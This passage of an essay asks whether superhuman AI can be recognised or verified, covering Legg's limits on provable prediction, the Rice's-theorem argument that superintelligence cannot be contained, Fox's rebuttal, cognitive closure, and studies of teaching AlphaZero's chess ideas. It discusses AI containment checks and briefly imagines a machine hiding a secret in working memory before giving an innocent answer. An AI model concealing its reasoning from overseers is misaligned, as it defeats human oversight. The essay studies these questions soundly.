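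Now suppose she asks each locksmith to design a safe that no burglar will be able to open for fifty years. Both designs look solid to her. To compare them, she would have to learn about locks, hire burglars or wait fifty years. She could compare the locksmiths earlier only because she could see whether the door was open.

We may be able to recognise success without knowing what a mind is trying to achieve. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could see that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. If the whole machine seemed very well designed, we might infer that its builders were superhumanly intelligent.

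That inference is weaker than the one about the locksmiths, because the builders may just have had more time. Yampolskiy quotes another Arbital passage, which notes that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, although people in both were biologically the same. Tenth-century engineers who came across a modern power station might have concluded that its builders had far better minds than their own. They would have been wrong about the individual builders, though perhaps right that our civilisation as a whole could do far more than theirs.

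### Where the argument still holds

The argument from definition holds for tasks where people can neither check the reasoning in parts nor observe an outcome. If they can do either, they have at least some way to judge.

For example, suppose two machines disagree about whether a new law will, on balance, have made people's lives better three hundred years from now, and neither can break its judgement into steps that we can assess. Everyone who asked will be dead by then, and even the people alive at the time won't be able to observe how people would have lived without the law. We therefore have no direct way to tell which machine's judgement is better. One of them could be far wiser than any human about such questions, and we might not be able to distinguish it from a machine that was merely confident.

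This claim is much smaller than the original one because it concerns only particular tasks. A machine that is superhuman at giving such advice might also be superhuman at tasks that people can check. Whether success at those tasks would justify trusting its legal advice depends on when it is reasonable to defer to experts. Some tasks can also be checked later, such as finding a cancer that doctors can't yet see on a scan.

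### How much better

A correct answer or a winning streak at chess shows that a mind was good enough to achieve it, but not how far the mind's ability extends beyond that. A bright student might factor 8051 on sight by noticing that it is 90² − 7², but a machine that could do the same with far larger numbers would give the same answer.

Forecasts of who will win have a similar weakness. Yudkowsky writes that the probability he puts on a Kasparov win reflects the degree to which he thinks Kasparov is the better player. But someone could forecast 90% because they are sure Kasparov wins nine games out of ten, or because they think there is a 90% chance that he always wins and a 10% chance that he always loses. The first person is sure how large the gap between the players is, while the second isn't certain who is better. It would take more than one game to tell which of them was right.

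Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that our surprise at an agent's actions is proportional to the difference in intelligence between us and the agent. But we can't measure that difference by how surprised we are, because a player that moves at random can also be very surprising.

The laws of nature limit what any mind can do. For example, according to another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. But these limits still allow for minds that are anywhere from slightly to enormously better than ours.

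Some tasks have a much lower ceiling. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives a simple tic-tac-toe program as an example of an AI that people can fully verify and explain. Perfect play is well known and always leads to at least a draw. A superintelligence could therefore do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old, and the score would not show how far apart they were in intelligence.

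## Do mathematical theorems show that superior intelligence cannot be proved?

Another, more technical argument that superior intelligence cannot be proved relies on theorems from logic and computer science rather than on the definition of "superhuman." Nobody disputes the main theorems, but they concern guarantees over infinitely many cases, and readers can easily take them to prove more than they do.

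### Predicting every pattern

Legg (2006), who also co-created the universal intelligence formula, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that we cannot use mathematics to certify very powerful prediction programs. He studied prediction because an agent that seeks rewards has to predict which actions will bring them, so limits on predictors also limit agents.

His setting is a guessing game. One program prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and another program, the predictor, reads the symbols so far and guesses the next one. The predictor must always produce a guess, but it can use any amount of time and memory. It learns a sequence if there is some point after which it never makes another mistake, even if nobody knows when that point comes. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, even if the sequence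 starts with a billion random digits.

Legg again measures how complex a sequence is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Let us call a predictor "good up to *n*" if it learns every sequence with a complexity of *n* or less. Legg shows that no short program is good up to an enormous *n*, even though the very simple predictor that always guesses 0 can learn some extremely complex sequences.

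He starts by showing that for every predictor there is a sequence on which it gets every guess wrong. To construct the sequence, he writes down the opposite of the predictor's first guess, shows it that symbol, writes down the opposite of its next guess, and so on. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at first and after that always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. Its sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which a small child could continue. Guessing at random doesn't solve the problem, because he can always write down the symbol that the predictor is less likely to guess, and it will then do no better than a coin toss.

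The defeating sequence can't be much more complex than the predictor. A program that prints it needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing each guess. Let *c* be the length of those instructions. If the predictor is good up to *n*, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity greater than *n*, because otherwise the predictor would have learned it. Therefore

n < K(sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c

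where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity. The predictor's own complexity must be more than *n* − *c*. If *c* were 50 bits, a predictor good up to 1,000 would have a complexity of more than 950 bits. (The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can be complex just because it contains a lot of random digits.)

Such predictors exist, and Legg describes one for each *n*. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and some number *h* of them print endless sequences. The predictor has *h* built in. Before each guess, it runs all these programs side by side until *h* of them have printed enough symbols, then copies the next symbol from one whose output matches everything seen so far. After enough symbols, its guesses are always right. Writing down *h* takes only slightly more than *n* bits, so the predictor is barely more complex than it has to be. But there is no general method for finding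 *h*, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop printing.

### Why the proof cannot exist

Suppose some mathematicians choose a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply. They write a program that goes through every possible proof in order, looking for one that shows some particular predictor is good up to a million. If the program finds such a proof, it prints the predictor and stops.

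The search program has to contain the axioms, the rules, search instructions and the number 1,000,000. Suppose everything except the number takes 5,000 bits. The number adds only a few dozen more. But a predictor that is good up to a million has a complexity of about a million, so no program much shorter than a million bits can print it. The search program is far too short, so it will never find the proof it is looking for. Since it checks every proof, no such proof exists.

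The same reasoning works for every sufficiently large *n*, because the search program grows only with the number of digits in *n*, while the predictor's complexity grows with *n* itself. So for any consistent formal system that can express these claims, there is a number *m* beyond which the system cannot prove that any predictor is good up to *n*, even though such predictors exist. (Strictly, the system must also prove only truths about predictors, or be strong enough to reproduce the reasoning above.)

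An old paradox works similarly. The phrase "the smallest positive whole number that nobody can describe in under fourteen words" has thirteen words, so it seems to describe the very number that nobody can describe so briefly.

Legg modelled his proof on one by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who had found a new way to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem is that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither proved nor refuted. Chaitin showed that each such system has a limit, and that it can't prove any particular string of digits to have a complexity above that limit, even though all but finitely many strings do.

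Chaitin's result also shows how strong the evidence for an unprovable claim can be. Suppose we toss a fair coin a million times and write down the results as a string of bits. Fewer than one in a thousand such strings have a complexity below 999,990 bits, because there aren't enough short programs to print more of them. We can therefore be more than 99.9% sure that our string has a complexity of at least 999,990 bits. But if the formal system's limit is lower than 999,990, nobody can prove this claim within the system.

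Legg writes that for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, *m* would be "in the order of 1000". He doesn't derive this figure, but if it is right, the limit isn't confined to absurdly large numbers, since a thousand bits is about as much information as a single text message.

### What Legg's theorem leaves open

Legg concluded that at some point the development of very general prediction programs "must become mainly an experimental endeavour". He expected people to test such programs when they could no longer prove things about them. No finite test can show that a predictor will never make another mistake on any of infinitely many sequences. But correctly predicting thousands of sequences that its designers had never seen is good evidence that a program is a powerful predictor.

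The theorem also applies to every mind that uses the formal system, however intelligent. A superintelligence couldn't find a proof either, because none exists in that system. It could raise the limit by adopting stronger axioms, but so could people, and both would need some reason to believe the new axioms. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that a superior mind could verify what humans can't.

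Legg's theorem also doesn't rule out proving that a machine predicts better than humans. Nobody has shown that any human is good up to 1,000 in Legg's sense, or even up to 100, so a machine might predict much better than any person and still be far below the level at which proof becomes impossible. Comparing two predictors on a particular sequence can be very easy. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, a predictor that starts with 1 and then alternates is always right, while one that starts with 0 and then repeats the previous symbol in the sequence is always wrong.

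The sequences that cause the trouble are also ones that nobody is likely to encounter. Legg proves that a simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program can, from some point on, print the *n*th symbol in fewer than 2^*n* steps. The predictor can fail only on sequences for which every program misses that limit again and again. At the 200th symbol, a computer that does a billion billion steps per second would need about 5 × 10^34 years to complete 2^*n* steps. Legg's predictor would also be far too slow to use, but it has been proved to eventually learn every sequence that anyone could realistically compute.

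### Rice's theorem and arbitrary machines

Other arguments rely on questions that no program can answer in every case. The most famous is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this for every program and input, using a trick much like the one that defeats a predictor. If someone claims to have a halting checker, we can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

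*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021; preprint 2016) applies the halting problem to AI safety. The argument starts with a hypothetical checker that can always determine whether a given program would harm humans. For any program T that is harmless in itself, we can write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

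"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. It concludes that no single algorithm can decide in every case whether to let such a machine act. It also uses a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 to argue that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

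Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what output a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide correctly in every case whether a given program has it. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program accepts exactly one password.

To apply the theorem to intelligence, suppose A is an intelligent program and a program that never answers anything is not intelligent. For any program T, we can build a program P that responds to every question by first running T, then ignoring the result and answering as A would. If T stops, P gives the same answers as A. If T never stops, P never answers. So anyone with a perfect intelligence checker could apply it to P to find out whether T stops.

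This rules out a single method that is right about every possible program, but it implies very little about any one program. We can see, for example, that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that we can predict what many individual programs will do despite the halting problem. They give the example of busy beavers, the programs of a given size that print the most symbols before stopping. No single method can identify busy beavers of every size, but a method exists for each size, and these methods must become more complex without limit as the size increases.

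Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a finite list of machines. If a laboratory owns fifty AI systems, a table with fifty entries could correctly list which of them are superhuman at chess. The theorem doesn't rule out filling in this table, though it provides no method for doing so.

An imperfect checker can also be useful. Suppose an inspector approves a program only when she has a proof that it is harmless, and rejects all others. She will never approve a harmful program, but she will reject many harmless ones. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a one-sided test. The test doesn't meet Alfonseca and colleagues' standard of containment, though, which requires the control strategy to let the machine act whenever there is no reason to predict harm.

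They concede that approximate methods might work, though at best with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero. They point out that people use their smartphones every day with no proof that the next app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt we could be so relaxed about a superintelligence, which is reasonable when a single mistake might be catastrophic. But that worry has little to do with whether we can recognise superior ability, which doesn't require certainty.

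### Slow answers and time limits

Fox (2024) replies in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Alfonseca and colleagues misapply Rice's theorem, because intelligence plausibly depends on more than inputs and outputs. If program T in the example above ran for a million years before stopping, the third program would give A's answers a million years late, but it would still count as equivalent to A under Rice's theorem. Fox suggests that if ChatGPT had taken a year to reply to each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, even if the replies were impressive.

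He calls a trait semantic if it depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, so two programs that always give the same answers either both have it or both lack it. All other traits are syntactic, such as having exactly twelve internal states, which anyone can check by counting. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits. Alfonseca and colleagues omit this restriction when they describe the theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine (the idealised computer used in these proofs), so their description is false as stated.

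Fox proves that a trait is syntactic if some programs have it and it requires them to finish within a time limit. Adding enough idle loops to a program that meets the limit makes it too slow without changing any of its answers. So if intelligence requires a certain speed, Rice's theorem can't show that it is undecidable.

Fox conjectures that intelligence requires a certain speed. He makes the same conjecture about superintelligence with more confidence, because a superintelligence would have to beat humans at every intellectual activity, including fast ones such as bullet chess. He also suspects, but doesn't prove, that containment is syntactic. His reason is that a machine could write a secret in its working memory and erase it before giving an innocent answer, and anyone watching the memory would learn the secret.

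Even if all these conjectures are right, it may still be impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. Fox proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable too, such as both having a given number of states and stopping on every input. He also proves that a trait is undecidable if it consists of a non-empty semantic trait plus a finite number of extra programs. He concludes only that nobody has proved intelligence undecidable.

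He is right about Rice's theorem, but a time limit may not help as much as it seems to. Suppose a program A is both intelligent and fast. For any program T, we can build a new program that, when asked a question of *n* characters, first runs T for *n* steps. It then answers as A would if T is still running, and gives a nonsense answer if T has stopped. The new program is almost as fast as A, and if T never stops, the new program is also just as intelligent. But if T stops after a thousand steps, the new program will give a nonsense answer to every question of a thousand characters or more. If that disqualifies it from being intelligent, then a perfect intelligence checker could again solve the halting problem, even though every program it checks answers promptly.

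This argument relies on questions of unlimited length, just as the argument from Rice's theorem relies on unlimited time, and humans can't handle either. Suppose we ask only whether a machine can correctly answer every question of up to a hundred characters within an hour. There are finitely many such questions, so if the machine's program contains no randomness, someone could in principle ask it each one and compare its answers with the correct ones.

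With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 strings of a hundred characters, so nobody could test a machine on all of them. Someone would also have to know the correct answers. These obstacles are serious, but they have nothing to do with undecidability. Sampling helps with the first. If a machine correctly answers a thousand questions chosen at random from a set, we can be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 0.3% of the questions in that set.

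Designers can also choose programs that they know how to prove things about. Fox quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who says that a machine treated as a black box "might as well have arrived from outer space", and that controlling such a machine is fortunately not our task. Fox accepts that designers have this choice in theory, but worries that this is becoming less true in practice, because even experts understand very little about how the most advanced AI systems work.

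### A hierarchy of computing power

Fox assumes that no physical system can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Some theorists reject this assumption for minds that keep developing indefinitely, and try to place human intelligence in a hierarchy that extends beyond ordinary computers.

They point out that a mind interacts with its surroundings and changes over time, whereas a classical Turing machine receives its input at the start and follows a fixed program. They represent a mind at any moment as a device with a finite number of internal states, and a mind that keeps developing as an endless series of such devices, each of which inherits some of its states from the one before. No single program has to generate the whole series, so the series can do things that a Turing machine can't. For example, the *n*th device could contain a table showing which programs of up to *n* bits eventually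 stop. Each table is finite, but together they would solve the halting problem.

These theorists show that there are infinitely many levels of such systems, and that each level can solve problems that the levels below it can't. They argue, without proof, that human-level intelligence lies no higher than Σ₂ in the arithmetical hierarchy, a standard ranking of problems that no computer can solve in general. The halting problem is at Σ₁, and a typical problem at Σ₂ is deciding whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs. If superintelligence means a level above the human one, making ordinary computers faster would never produce it.

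The argument assumes that thinking is a form of computation, which many people accept. It also assumes that minds can develop without end, and in ways that no program could generate. But people live for about two and a half billion seconds and take in a finite amount of information. In principle, a finite device with a large enough table of responses could reproduce everything humans have ever said or done. Nobody could therefore tell from a mind's behaviour which level of the hierarchy it belonged to.

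The levels also have little to do with who performs better. Chess has a finite number of positions, so in principle a table could list the best move in each. By the standards of this hierarchy, chess is therefore trivial, and a world champion and a beginner face the same problem. A machine could beat every human at chess without being on a higher level than they are, or be on a much higher level and still lose to a child because it ran out of time.

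## Could a superior intelligence be unrecognisable to us?

People can compare themselves with a chess program because both play the same game. But a mind might be so unlike ours that we had no activity in common to compare. Some philosophers think humans can never understand certain parts of reality. If a machine understood those parts, we might mistake its best work for nonsense or fail to notice that it was thinking.

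### Truths beyond human reach

Colin McGinn introduced the idea of cognitive closure in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Closure depends on the type of mind, so a monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot. A theory that is closed to us could still be true.

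McGinn thinks humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. We know our experiences by introspection and the brain through our senses, and he argues that neither source can give us a concept that connects the two. He thinks some natural property of the brain explains the connection, and that a different kind of mind might be able to understand it.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor called a mind epistemically bounded if its own structure limits which thoughts it can have. He saw no good reason to think humans are the one species without such limits.

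Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), compares us with people who permanently have the minds of nine-year-olds and could never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like them, Maxwell's equations would still describe electricity and magnetism, even though nobody could think of them. One of these people might speculate that some things are beyond the understanding of anyone like him, and he would be right. Nagel thinks we could be in the same position.

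These arguments make it plausible that some truths are beyond our understanding, but we might still be able to recognise a mind that knew them. Nine-year-olds can tell that adults know more than they do, although they would have much more trouble judging which of two physicists was better, or whether someone was a crank.

McGinn's own example, consciousness, is harder to check. Suppose a machine claimed to have explained consciousness in terms no human could follow. We could ask it to predict from brain scans what volunteers would say they were feeling, and check its predictions. But a machine might predict people's reports perfectly without knowing why there is any feeling behind them. Its success would show that it was superhuman at predicting reports, but not whether it had explained consciousness.

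McGinn may also have set the limits of human understanding too low. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that being unable to make intuitive sense of a true theory doesn't imply being unable to represent it. For example, nobody can picture four-dimensional space-time, but physicists write down equations for it and use them every day. Diana Pérez points out that one of McGinn's main reasons for closure is the view that the mind is modular, or made up of specialised parts. Anyone who thinks that humans are general learners has less reason to accept his conclusion.

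### Could we call it thought?

Donald Davidson's "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) casts doubt on the idea of a completely alien mind. We take a creature's noises to be a language because we can interpret at least some of them. Davidson argues that evidence that we could never translate any of the noises would therefore equally be evidence that they weren't a language. We would then have no grounds for attributing to the creature thoughts that we could never understand.

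Davidson considers whether an intermediary could give us evidence of a language we can't translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian speaker tells us that he is translating Plutonian, which we can't translate. Davidson argues that we would then wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly. The same doubt would arise if a machine we understood described another, which we didn't understand, as brilliant.

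Davidson's argument concerns what we would have grounds to believe, and those grounds can mislead. A good compression program, for example, removes patterns from a text because it can describe them more briefly. The better it does this, the more its output looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't have the program. Two machines exchanging messages compressed this way could be discussing physics while we took the signal for static. Davidson would be right that we had no reason to call it a conversation, even though it was one. Nagel makes a similar objection, that one of the permanent nine-year-olds in his own example could use Davidson's argument to dismiss a speculation that was true.

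A complete lack of common ground is also an extreme case, and AI systems built for human tasks are not that alien. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) shows that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the activity of its neural network. That network is very different from a human brain, but AlphaZero and people play on the same board, by the same rules and with the same aim, and this seems to have been enough to produce many of the same concepts in both.

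### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind could be beyond us, because humans are universal explainers, able in principle to create and understand any explanation that any other being could. On this view, a superior machine could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we could make up for both with time and technology.

DragonGod, a LessWrong user, takes a similar position and rejects the popular comparison of humans facing a superintelligence to ants facing humans. He thinks that minds became universal learners somewhere between the honeybee and the human, and that no further jump of this kind lies ahead. Some concepts are too large for a person's working memory, but pen and paper or a laptop can get around that. He anticipates the objection that an ant's brain may also be a universal computer, and answers that nobody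 can teach an ant how to compute anything it likes, whereas people invented this and can learn it.

One commenter asked which part of this argument a chimpanzee could not have made while looking at an ant, shortly before humans arrived. A chimpanzee has no concept of universal computation, so it couldn't have made the argument. But the commenter's worry still applies, because a creature at any level might be convinced by some argument that it is at the top and be unable to recognise any flaw in it.

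Another asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, then asked the same about 80 and 90. If the boundary is sharp, someone should be able to say roughly where it falls and why ten points matter so much there. If it is fuzzy, some mind may be more of a universal learner than the cleverest human. DragonGod could reply that some people pass the threshold and others don't, just as a heap of uranium sustains a chain reaction only if it is large enough. He would then have to explain why the threshold lies within the human range, and his claim would no longer apply to humans in general.

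A third commenter asked what we would observe if there were something humans could never understand. We would see people try to understand it and fail, which is also what we see when a problem is merely hard. Even a thousand years of failure would therefore not settle whether humans can understand something, although one person's success would prove that they can.

### Executing a program is not understanding it

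The most rigorous argument for universality comes from computer science. A person with a pen, unlimited paper and unlimited time can carry out any program a computer can run, one step at a time. If a superintelligent machine is a computer, that person could in principle work through everything it does.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) reports that the chess program Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second. If it evaluates five million and a clerk needs a minute for each, he would have to work day and night for nine and a half years to reproduce one second of its computation. He would actually need more than a minute for each position, because every evaluation involves a neural network.

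At the end, the clerk would have an excellent move and no idea why it was good. He wouldn't need to know that the symbols represented chess. The philosopher John Searle used a similar case, the Chinese room, to argue that a computer doesn't understand Chinese just because it runs the right program. People still dispute his conclusion about computers, but few would say that the man following the instructions has learned Chinese.

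Deutsch's claim is about explanations, so he could say that the clerk should stop copying symbols and look for the ideas behind them. The clerk might find some, but the theorem about universal computers doesn't guarantee that every correct answer has an explanation short enough for a person to take in. A move might be best only because of how several million lines of play turn out, with no pattern that summarises them. The clerk could check any one of those lines and look up his notes on the rest, but he could never consider them together.

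A mind with a vastly larger memory might make arguments too long for any person to follow in a lifetime. Deutsch and DragonGod would call this a difference of degree, and they may be right. That makes little practical difference to someone who has to judge the machine today, because she can't follow an argument that takes ten thousand years any more than one that nobody could ever follow. But if they are right, people should be able to pick out one piece of a machine's knowledge and learn it by working at it. Researchers have tried this with chess.

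### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had and humans didn't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; first version released in 2023). All four were current or former world champions, about as strong a human baseline as individual players can provide.

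When AlphaZero reads a position, each layer of its neural network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations, and this shows which line of play it prefers and which it considers inferior. For each candidate concept they looked for a vector *v* that satisfied

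v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activity *t* moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in an inferior one. In other words, the concept must be at least as present in the good line as in the bad one all the way through. (For plans that aim to prevent something, the inequality goes the other way.) Among the vectors that satisfied this, they chose one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours vectors that use few of the numbers.

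Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on some positions involving each concept and tested it on others. They chose a version that rarely picked the same moves as the final one in those positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining vector was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Out of a thousand candidates, about seventeen would survive both filters.

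Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to the players. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
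|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined total of correct solutions rose from 13 to 24. (The reported gain for the fourth player, 6 percentage points, fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.) Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

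In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre of the board. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a very bad trade. White was better after this, but would have been lost if the Black pawn had still been on its original square. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

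Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence would be far weaker than with an error of 0.12.

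Practice might also explain some of the improvement. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned that the answer tended to be a strange move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but think that players this experienced already look for strange moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped to test these explanations. They made this comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, but the main text doesn't describe one for the grandmasters.

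Even if the gains are real, the experiment couldn't show that humans can learn everything AlphaZero knows, because the first filter discarded whatever the weaker program didn't learn. It does suggest that the best human players could learn some ideas they had missed in a short time, using only a handful of examples. It also suggests that people can learn an idea without being able to state it. Schut and colleagues admit they couldn't say exactly what the puzzles for the concept with the queen sacrifice had in common.

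*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether people have learned a machine's concept by asking them to predict whether it applies in new cases, such as unfamiliar chess positions, and comparing their answers with the machine's. A person could pass by relying on a superficial feature that usually accompanies the concept, so the new cases have to be varied enough to catch this.

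### Later attempts

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in which people had an easier lesson to learn. The 1,155 participants collected points by moving through networks of linked nodes. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but most people avoid early losses. Participants belonged to groups of five successive generations, each able to learn from the one before. Fifteen groups were entirely human. In another fifteen, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had practised on a thousand networks.

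In the all-human groups, only one of 600 people found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In every mixed group, at least one person in the generation after the machines learned it, and in nine of the fifteen groups people still used it in the last generation. The participants could see their predecessors' scores but didn't know which of them were machines. Of those who could learn directly from a machine, 90% chose to do so, which suggests that most recognised the better player before they understood its strategy.

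The strategy was not very deep. People also accept an early loss for a later gain when they pay for a university course. Brinkmann and colleagues say that people could have discovered the strategy but rarely did. The machines' advantage was practice, since in five minutes they completed a thousand networks while the humans completed six. Deutsch's view allows this sort of difference. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this case with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but has not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

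Putting a machine's ideas into words has proved difficult. Press and Golubev asked language models to explain why Stockfish preferred one move to another by naming features of the resulting positions. They scored each feature by how well it separated good positions from bad ones in examples the model hadn't seen. The model Fable 5 scored 3.1% when they only asked it for features, mostly because it picked irrelevant details such as the square a queen stood on. It scored 29.6%, the best result of any model, when they had it first build a library of general chess ideas and then choose from it.

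They also showed pairs of explanations to fifteen titled players, who preferred the ones drawn from a library 59.9% of the time. The margin of error includes 50%, and when two players judged the same pair they agreed only 63% of the time. Preferring an explanation also doesn't show that a player learned from it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports a study that tested learning. People practised on electrical circuits, then faced two related kinds of problem. Some taught themselves, while others read explanations by language models or human experts. The paper concluded that the models' explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy. The experts could explain that strategy, so the failure reflects the models' teaching rather than any limit on human understanding.

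### Superiority with no room to show

A superior mind could also escape notice on a task we understand well, if no mind can do much better at it than we do. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaotic systems limit prediction in this way, because small errors grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than guessing the historical average for that place.

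If errors in a forecast double every two days, a machine that measured the atmosphere twice as precisely as we do could forecast two days further ahead. A thousandfold improvement in precision would add only about twenty days, and a millionfold about forty. Heninger and Johnson add that uncertainty at the scale of atoms sets a limit no measurement can get past.

Because weather is chaotic, a superintelligence asked whether it would rain on a particular afternoon next year could do little better than quote the average. Its answer would be much like ours even if it knew more about the weather than we do. It might still find statistical patterns that people have missed, and we could check those against the records over enough seasons.

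## When do results settle the comparison without anyone following the reasoning?

People can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather without knowing how it reached them. The same is true of any task with visible results, and games have some of the clearest results.

### Rating players by their results

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the usual method of rating chess players. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is

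E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo system, two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A rating lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 means about 0.99. After a game, each rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected one, so nobody has to look at the moves. If the multiplier is 20, a player who beats an equal gains 10 points, while one who beats an opponent rated 400 points lower gains fewer than 2.

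When a program beats people so reliably that their games can't show the size of the gap, the formula can also estimate it from games with other programs. Each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If one program outscores the world champion by 10 to 1, and a newer program outscores the first by 10 to 1, the formula puts the newer program 800 points above the champion and predicts a score of 100 to 1, though the two have never played.

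This assumes that a single number captures each player's strength. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors, all three may end up with the same rating, and the formula will wrongly predict that they are evenly matched.

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, a margin that luck could easily produce between equals. Manheim says games between programs show that computers didn't become much better than the best grandmasters until about a decade later. He contrasts relying on game results with asking grandmasters to grade a program's moves. Grading would have worked well in 1970 and for decades afterward, but by the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won. They might have marked a program down for a blunder when it had found a winning sacrifice.

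### Where ratings give out

A rating is relative to the pool of players in which someone earned it, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change none of the predictions. Top human chess players and top programs rarely play each other, so little ties their two rating scales together. The strongest programs have ratings above 3,500 on the lists that compare programs, while the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Taken at face value, that difference of more than 600 points gives the programs an expected score of about 0.97. The programs would undoubtedly win, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

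When programs play almost perfectly, draws shrink the rating gap between the stronger and the weaker. Suppose one program wins two games out of a hundred against another and draws the rest. It has never lost, but its score of 51% gives it a lead of only about seven Elo points. Researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw (Ismail, 2022, *Political economy of superhuman AI*). Even a perfect checkers program therefore can't win unless its opponent makes a mistake. Organisers of computer chess tournaments partly get around this problem by starting games from positions that favour one side and having each program play both sides.

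Ratings also depend on one player's gain being the other's loss, as in chess. Ismail uses the centipede game to argue that it isn't always clear what "superhuman" would mean in other games. In one version, two players alternate for up to ten turns. On turn *k*, the player to move can either let the game continue or stop it, taking *k* + 1 dollars and leaving *k* − 1 for the other. If nobody stops, the player who moved last gets 10 dollars and the other gets 12.

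The player on turn ten gets 11 dollars by stopping and 10 by passing. The player on turn nine can foresee this, and so should stop first and take 10 dollars instead of 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player should stop on turn one, taking 2 dollars and leaving the other with nothing. In experiments with long games of this kind, the great majority of people pass on the first turn, and they usually earn more as a result.

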